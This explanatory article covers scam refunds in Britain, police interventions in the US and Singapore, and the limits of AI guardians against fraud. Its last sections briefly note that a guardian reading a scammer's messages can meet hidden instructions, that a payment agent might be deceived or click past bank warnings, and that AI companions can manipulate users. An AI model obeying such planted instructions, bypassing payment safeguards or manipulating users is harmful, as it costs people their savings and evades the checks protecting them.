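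A bank may refuse to refund a customer who was very careless, and may deduct up to £100 from any refund. Neither rule applies if a vulnerability materially affected the customer's ability to protect themselves, according to the PSR. Banks decide who is vulnerable, and the share of claims in which they judged the customer vulnerable ranged from 2% at one bank to 38% at another. This often makes little difference, since banks rejected only about 3% of claims for carelessness. But one bank rejected more than a quarter, so whether it recognised a customer as vulnerable could decide whether they got their savings back.

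The deduction matters most for small scams. If someone loses £70 to a fake delivery fee, a bank that deducts £100 from refunds owes them nothing. Software can run such scams especially cheaply, and the number of low-value scam payments in Britain rose again in 2025.

Victims must also claim within 13 months of their last payment, so someone who still believes in a fake investment long after that payment may miss the deadline. Frontier Economics cites data from Refundee, a company that represents fraud victims, suggesting that investment scams may take up to 18 months on average to come to light.

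Many other victims fall outside the rule. Banks refunded 88% of the money lost in covered scams during the first 18 months, but only 301,500 of 438,300 claims were covered (PSR, 2026). Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud* lists card payments, international transfers and cryptocurrency among the exclusions.

Victims in the United States have less protection. Federal law covers transfers that someone else made without the victim's permission, but generally not transfers that a scammer tricked the victim into making.

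### What police can do, and what it costs

Police can sometimes reach victims who don't know they are victims. In Operation Level Up, the FBI looks for people paying into fake cryptocurrency investments and contacts them. It notified 3,780 people in 2025, and 78% of them had not realised they were being scammed, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Crypto fraud tops FBI's annual crime report*.

The Singapore Police Force estimates that it and its partners prevented at least S$127.1 million in losses in the first half of 2026 by contacting people during a scam. Victims lost S$410.6 million in that period, so if the estimate is right, losses would have been about 31% higher without these interventions, though nobody can know for certain how much these people would have sent.

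Once the money has gone, police recover much less of it. The FBI's recovery team froze $679 million in 2025, or 58% of the money in the cases it handled, according to Security Point Break (2026). The frozen money was about 3% of all losses reported to the FBI's complaint centre.

Cryptocurrency is especially hard to get back. In the first half of 2026, police in Singapore froze cryptocurrency equal to about 12% of cryptocurrency losses, compared with 26% for other losses. Tom's Hardware reports that Americans lost more than $333 million through Bitcoin ATMs in 2025, and most victims were over 60. These machines turn cash into cryptocurrency without a bank employee who might ask what the money is for.

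Singapore's police can also order banks to block a person's accounts if they have reason to believe the person will pay a scammer. Mothership (2026) describes a 75-year-old woman who sent about S$600,000 over three to four years to a man posing as Elon Musk. She has a daughter, but the payments ended only when the police issued such an order.

Police had issued 12 restriction orders by 15 February 2026, according to the Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026). They lifted one because they judged the person was no longer at risk. Two others ended only because they had reached the limit of five extensions, and nine were still in force. The original order and each extension last 30 days, according to The Standard's *Singapore banks on world first to stop cyber scams*, so the restrictions can last about six months. That may be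 too short for someone who has believed a scammer for years.

Some members of parliament called the power intrusive, according to MyJoyOnline. A person under an order needs police permission to withdraw money, even for groceries. Ten of the 12 people under orders asked for money for daily expenses, and police approved all ten requests. The government has decided not to prioritise milder restrictions, such as a cap on transfers, because banks said these would require major changes to their systems.

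Supporters can argue that the scammer has already taken away the victim's free choice, and that most victims would be grateful once they learned the truth. But police can be wrong, and a competent adult has the right to spend savings unwisely. An order could also discourage people from asking for help if they expect to lose control of their accounts when they admit to a scam.

With only 12 orders, all meant as a last resort, the overall loss of autonomy has been small. That loss could grow because the Parliament of Singapore's *Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill* (2026) would extend such orders from banks to other service providers, which might have to limit their services or disable accounts.

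### Could an AI be the guardian?

An AI could watch for manipulation all day, which no relative can do. Banks already use machine learning to find suspicious payments, and a phone assistant could warn its user when a new online friend starts to mention investments. But Fan and colleagues describe existing detectors' accuracy as inconsistent. Detectors recognise blatant AI persuasion fairly easily but have trouble with subtle cues, and a romance-baiting scam may contain little else for weeks.

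False alarms are a problem even for a good detector, because scams are a tiny share of payments. After the refund rule began, British customers lost about £116 to APP scams for every £1 million they sent through the country's main instant payment system. Suppose that 100 payments in every million are scams, and that a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of genuine payments:

- Scams flagged: 0.90 × 100 = 90
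- Genuine payments flagged: 0.01 × 999,900 ≈ 10,000

More than 99% of the alarms would be false. A customer who makes 30 payments a month would face a false alarm about once every three months, which most people could tolerate. If the bank used a stricter setting for older customers and wrongly flagged 5% of their payments, a 75-year-old who made as many payments would have to justify three genuine ones every two months. She might find this humiliating, or get used to clicking past the warning.

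An AI guardian also needs access to private messages. If it alerts a son whenever his mother talks to someone new, he learns about her new friends as well as any scammers. The guardian also reads whatever a scammer writes, so it can encounter hidden instructions like any other agent.

### Agents that pay and companions that listen

Most bank safeguards are designed for a person making the payment. If an agent has standing permission to pay, no bank employee can ask its user what the money is for, and the agent may be able to click through an automatic warning by itself.

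Refunds are uncertain too. Frontier Economics defines an authorised push payment (APP) scam as manipulating, deceiving or persuading a consumer into authorising a payment. It's unclear whether this covers a user whose agent was deceived while she was asleep, though rules on unauthorised payments might help her. A spending limit, or a confirmation step that the agent can't complete, would protect her whether or not the definition covers her.

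Someone who talks to a manipulative AI companion has even fewer guardians. The bank may see only a monthly subscription, and police usually have no crime to investigate. The operator can read the conversations but may profit from them. Only family and friends are left to step in, but most American adolescents who turn to chatbots when they are upset don't tell their parents. An adult who lives alone and confides only in the app may have nobody who would notice a change.
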